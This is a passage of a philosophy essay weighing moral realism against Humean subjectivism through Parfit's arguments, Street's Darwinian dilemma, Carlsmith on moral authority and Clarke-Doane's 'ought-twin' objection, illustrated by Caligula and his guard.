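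Most people probably agree with him that it is reasonable to care little about a future taste for money, but think it foolish to care little about a future broken neck. Parfit can explain the difference by saying that agony matters and a taste for money doesn't matter much. A subjectivist needs another explanation, and the transfer principle is too general to provide one.

### From one's own agony to other people's

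If the agony argument succeeds, it shows that Caligula has a reason to avoid his own future agony, but not that he has a reason to care about anyone else's. Sobel points out that to refute the view that all reasons come from what people happen to favour, Parfit would have to go back to something like the older claim that everyone has reasons to be moral.

Parfit also believed that claim. *Does anything matter*, a short account of his views, compares the truth that I have a reason to avoid future agony with the truth that 1 + 1 = 2. It adds that people can have reasons, though not always conclusive ones, to prevent the agony of others.

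One natural argument is that if my future agony gives me a reason because of what agony is like, a stranger's agony should give me one too, because it feels the same way. In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Nagel similarly asked why someone who must heed his later self may ignore other people. Sobel replies, much as he did to Markovits, that the later self, unlike other people, is the same agent.

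Some realists could give that reply too. They could hold that agony gives its sufferer a reason to avoid it, whatever the sufferer wants, but gives nobody else a reason. This view is objective, but it gives Caligula no reason to stop, so realism alone doesn't condemn him. Realists have to add that one person's agony gives everyone else a reason too. Most people find this very plausible, and someone who sees a child's fingers caught in a car door doesn't first ask whose child it is. But the added claim is a substantive moral one, and Caligula rejects it.

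### The incoherence argument

Parfit also argued that idealising subjectivism undermines itself. In the version that Jurjako discusses, the argument involves three claims, which I have shortened:

- What people have most reason to do is whatever would best fulfil the desires they would have if they had rationally considered all the relevant facts.
- Before important decisions, people ought to learn more about the possible outcomes, so that their desires are better informed.
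- Outcomes may have features that give people reasons to want them or to prevent them.

Idealising subjectivists assert the first claim and hardly anyone denies the second. Parfit thinks neither makes sense without the third. If nothing about an operation could be a reason to want or refuse it, a patient would have no point in reading the leaflet. But he means that the operation's own features supply the reasons, whatever the patient's attitudes, and subjectivists can't accept that.

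Tanyi (2026), in *Naturalism, Normativity, and Reasons*, suspects that Parfit has something like Enoch's challenge in mind. If so, Sobel thinks his reply to Enoch works against Parfit too. The patient reads the leaflet to find out what she is choosing, even if her desires settle the matter afterwards.

Jurjako prefers to amend the third claim so that the operation's features can give the patient reasons, but only because of how she would respond to them if she were rational. Tanyi worries that this makes subjectivism true by definition and so exposes it to another of Parfit's objections. Suppose a man who wants to live is standing on a railway track and a train is coming. If "he has a reason to jump" just means that jumping would serve his desires, then telling him so adds nothing to what he already knew, and a claim about reasons ought to add something.

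Jurjako answers that a theory can say what makes it true that the man has a reason without saying what the word "reason" means. That seems right, since a theory can also say what makes a bowl brittle without saying what "brittle" means. The incoherence argument therefore adds little to Enoch's challenge. It also wouldn't trouble Caligula, who already has all the relevant information.

### Why evolved attitudes would match independent values

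Realists, who think some things are good or bad independently of anyone's attitudes, face the question of how people find out which. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that evolution makes this hard to explain. Ancestors who cared for their children left more descendants than those who didn't, and most people now take a child's hunger to be a reason to feed the child. Natural selection has had a similar influence on many other values. Street asks realists how that influence is related to the independent truth.

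If the evolutionary influences on people's values have no relation to objective values, it would be a remarkable coincidence if people's values were anywhere near correct. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the boat's course. The other possibility, that natural selection favoured ancestors who could detect what was really valuable, is a poor explanation, because feeding one's children leads to more grandchildren whether or not it is objectively good. If human beings had evolved from something like the wasps whose larvae eat live caterpillars, they might find it as obvious as 1 + 1 = 2 that a caterpillar's agony doesn't matter.

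Jurjako goes further, arguing that if evolution explains why people think they have reasons to look after their children, there is no need for independent facts that make the thought true. Sun objects that this works only against realists who think moral facts exist over and above natural facts. If badness were a natural property, it might be one of the causes of people's beliefs about it. Jurjako replies that the natural facts in the evolutionary story are mostly facts about human psychology, so if a realist identifies values with them, those values will depend on minds.

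Reitsma suspects a fallacy, since a belief from an unreliable source can still be true. A man who believes that his train leaves at noon because he dreamt it might be right. But he would have no good reason to rely on the dream, and Street worries that people likewise have no good reason to rely on their deepest values.

Realists mainly reply that there is a relation, but that it isn't detection. Suppose that agony is bad. Injuries threaten survival, so creatures evolved to intensely dislike how injuries feel, and reflective creatures came to judge that such states are bad. Their judgment is correct even though badness played no part in producing it. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, gives an argument of this kind about pleasure and pain. He argues that evolution has pushed people's judgments towards the truth if pain really is bad, and that if it isn't, their values are badly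 mistaken and realists should admit it. Either way, he thinks, the dilemma raises no doubts that realists didn't already face. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, defends the more direct answer that moral attitudes do track moral facts, and argues that the main objections to it fail.

An obvious objection to Skarsaune's reply is that "agony is bad" is one of the evolved beliefs under suspicion. Realists can answer that nobody could show that eyesight is reliable without relying on it. Another common response to the dilemma, described in the course handout *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street’s Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), is that the same reasoning would show that reasons for belief, including those for believing in evolution, also depend on people's attitudes.

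These answers show that a realist can consistently trust some evolved values, but they do little to show that Caligula is the one who is wrong. A philosophical wasp could say that caterpillars' agony doesn't matter, that evolution luckily made wasps indifferent to it, and that wasps therefore have the right values. Eyesight is different because we can independently explain how light from a table reaches the eye. The reply is also better at explaining why people are right about their own pain than about a stranger's. Some realists think this helps them, because natural selection would hardly have favoured equal concern for strangers, so people who believe in it must have reached that belief by reasoning. Perhaps they did, but they may have reasoned from evolved sympathies that a wasp or a Caligula doesn't have.

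### A true ranking of outcomes

Suppose the realist solves all these problems and there is a correct ranking of outcomes, with torture near the bottom. In *Subjectivism and moral authority*, Carlsmith asks how much this would add. On a simple subjectivist picture, each agent has their own ranking, and the realist adds one more and calls it the true one.

Carlsmith imagines that the true ranking of outcomes is utilitarian and puts those with more pleasure higher. Someone could then tell the men beating the homeless man that they are failing to maximise pleasure, which is the thing to maximise. The men would be making a mistake, but so is the man who refuses chemotherapy, and his mistake doesn't entitle anyone to order him about. Carlsmith also suggests that people with the true values would be partly lucky to have them. An AI system that wants only paperclips "couldn't help the utility function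 it was programmed with", and it is hard to see why its bad luck should give anyone authority over it.

Utilitarians face a version of this difficulty even among themselves. They readily say that one outcome is better than another, then add that people are obliged to bring about the best one. To explain what this obligation is, they often appeal to the good effects of blaming people who don't comply. But blame doesn't always have good effects, and Carlsmith thinks this leaves the obligation obscure.

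A realist can answer that this picture leaves out the most important objective facts. Perhaps there are independent truths about what people must do and what they owe each other, as well as about which outcomes are better. The homeless man would then have a claim against his attackers, as a lender has against a borrower, and a passer-by who says "Stop" would be upholding it. This account includes authority, which the ranking of outcomes left out, but it doesn't explain what authority is or why such a fact should bind someone who is indifferent to it. Carlsmith finds authority hard to characterise on any metaethical view, so the realist may be no worse off here than defenders of other views.

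Suppose Ana learns, from a source she trusts completely, that other people's agony is objectively the best thing there is. She would probably be appalled, and she might well go on helping people. If the same source told her she had added up her bills wrongly, she would just correct the total. Ana seems to care more about people in pain than about whatever is objectively valuable.

Realists usually reply that the example is impossible because, if agony is bad, it is necessarily bad. What the source told Ana would then be as impossible as seven being even. Realists may be right, but she can still consider what she would do if she came to believe the source. If she would refuse to torture anyone, the independent truth doesn't have quite as much authority over her as realists say.

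### Knowing what one ought to do

In *Good as Usual* (2025), the philosopher Timothy Williamson defends realism about value. According to Clarke-Doane's *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (2026), Williamson holds that people who talk about what is good or what they ought to do often state mind-independent truths, and that they know many of these truths. He calls his view anti-exceptionalist because he thinks value needs no special treatment. On his general theory of properties, practically any predicate that sorts things into those it applies to and those it doesn't has a corresponding property. "Wrong" is such a predicate, so realism about wrongness requires little beyond this general theory.

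Williamson uses this to answer an objection from Street. She imagines two communities that call different things "good", and says that no standard independent of their attitudes determines whose use is better. Williamson asks why this should stop both communities from stating mind-independent truths. Botanists count tomatoes as fruit and cooks don't, yet both say true things about tomatoes, and their attitudes determine only what the word "fruit" refers to. He adds that one community's distinction might still be more natural than the other's, meaning that it better matches how the world is divided up.

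Clarke-Doane accepts nearly all of this but thinks it isn't enough to settle what to do. If properties are abundant, there is also a property very like being what one ought to do, but which applies to different acts. He calls the word for this property "ought-twin". Suppose that in some emergency you ought to kill one person to save five, but you ought-twin to let the five die. You know both facts and still have to decide what to do. Pointing out that you ought to follow "ought" doesn't help, because you also ought-twin to follow "ought-twin".

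When Ana called torture A-wrong and Caligula called mercy C-wrong, the realist said that there was a further fact about which standard was correct. Caligula can agree that Ana's standard is correct, observe that his own is C-correct, and continue torturing people.

Clarke-Doane considers several replies on Williamson's behalf. One is that people can know what they ought to do without feeling moved to do it. He grants that this may be so, but he is asking what to decide, not what would motivate anyone. Another reply is that "ought" picks out a more natural property than its twin. He answers with an example from the philosopher Matti Eklund, who imagines a community whose word for "tasty" happens to match a real chemical division. Nobody would conclude that its members had better taste in food. A realist might also deny that the twin property exists, but then the question is whether to act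 on the only property there is.

The most ambitious reply is that knowing what one ought to do is the same as settling what to do. Clarke-Doane answers that settling is either one more fact, in which case it has a twin as well, or something other than knowledge, such as a commitment or an intention. He thinks the only way to escape the problem is to hold that judgments about what one ought to do express decisions.

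He is right that no piece of knowledge makes a decision for anyone. But this is not as damaging to realists in particular as it sounds. The argument requires only that claims about what one ought to do state facts, as he says himself, and subjectivists usually assume that too. When Ruth the nurse learned that her ideal self would be cruel, she could still ask what to do about it. A realist can add that a man who knows he ought to stop but carries on is an ordinary kind of wrongdoer, and that no theory would have prevented him. The realist does have to give up the hope that Caligula would have nothing left to decide once he knew the moral facts.

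### What to tell Caligula and his guard

Neither a realist nor a Humean is likely to persuade Caligula to stop hurting his victims. But the realist can tell him that their agony is a reason for him to stop, and this is true if realism is. The realist can support the claim by pointing out that Caligula would hate to be in agony because of what it is like, and that it is no different for his victims. A Humean can't use this argument unless it connects to something Caligula cares about, and may have to fall back on warning him that his guards could turn on him.

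They also describe Caligula differently to other people. The realist says he is ignoring a reason, while the Humean says he is cruel and dangerous and, by his own standards, missing nothing. In *Précis of the Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, Jurjako (2026) says that a rational person who won't go along with the reasons others endorse would have a practical problem rather than a normative one. Such a person probably wouldn't live long if they were stubborn and powerless, but Caligula has an army and may not have even that practical problem.

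Most people want to say, as the realist does, that Caligula is ignoring a reason to stop. But if no amount of thought would ever show him that reason, he begins to resemble a colour-blind man who ignores a red light. People would take away the man's driving licence without thinking him wicked. The realist therefore needs to explain why blindness to other people's pain deserves blame. One possibility is that Caligula isn't blind to it and knows he ought to stop. Otherwise the realist may have to point to what Caligula wants, as the Humean does.

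Suppose one of Caligula's guards is alone with the keys and wondering whether to let the prisoners out. If he pities them, he has a reason to do so on both theories. He also needs to know the same facts on either view: that the prisoners are in pain, the key fits and the corridor is empty. Clarke-Doane makes a similar point about a drowning child. A rescuer has to know that the child is drowning and that he can help, but not that helping would be good.

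The guard may instead be unsure, having grown up believing that an emperor's pleasure outweighs a prisoner's pain. A realist will tell him that there is a right answer and that he could get it wrong. This might make him think harder or defer to the palace priest. A Humean will tell him that the answer depends on what he would care about if he saw the situation clearly, and may suggest that he go and see the prisoners.

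The theories differ most if the guard wouldn't care about the prisoners however clearly he saw them. On a Humean view, he is then like the man at the pond, and has no reason to turn the key unless it would get him something else he wants, such as a reward from the prisoners' families. The realist can say that he has an excellent reason to turn it, because people are in agony behind the door. Most of us believe this about him, which counts in realism's favour even if the reason doesn't move him to act.
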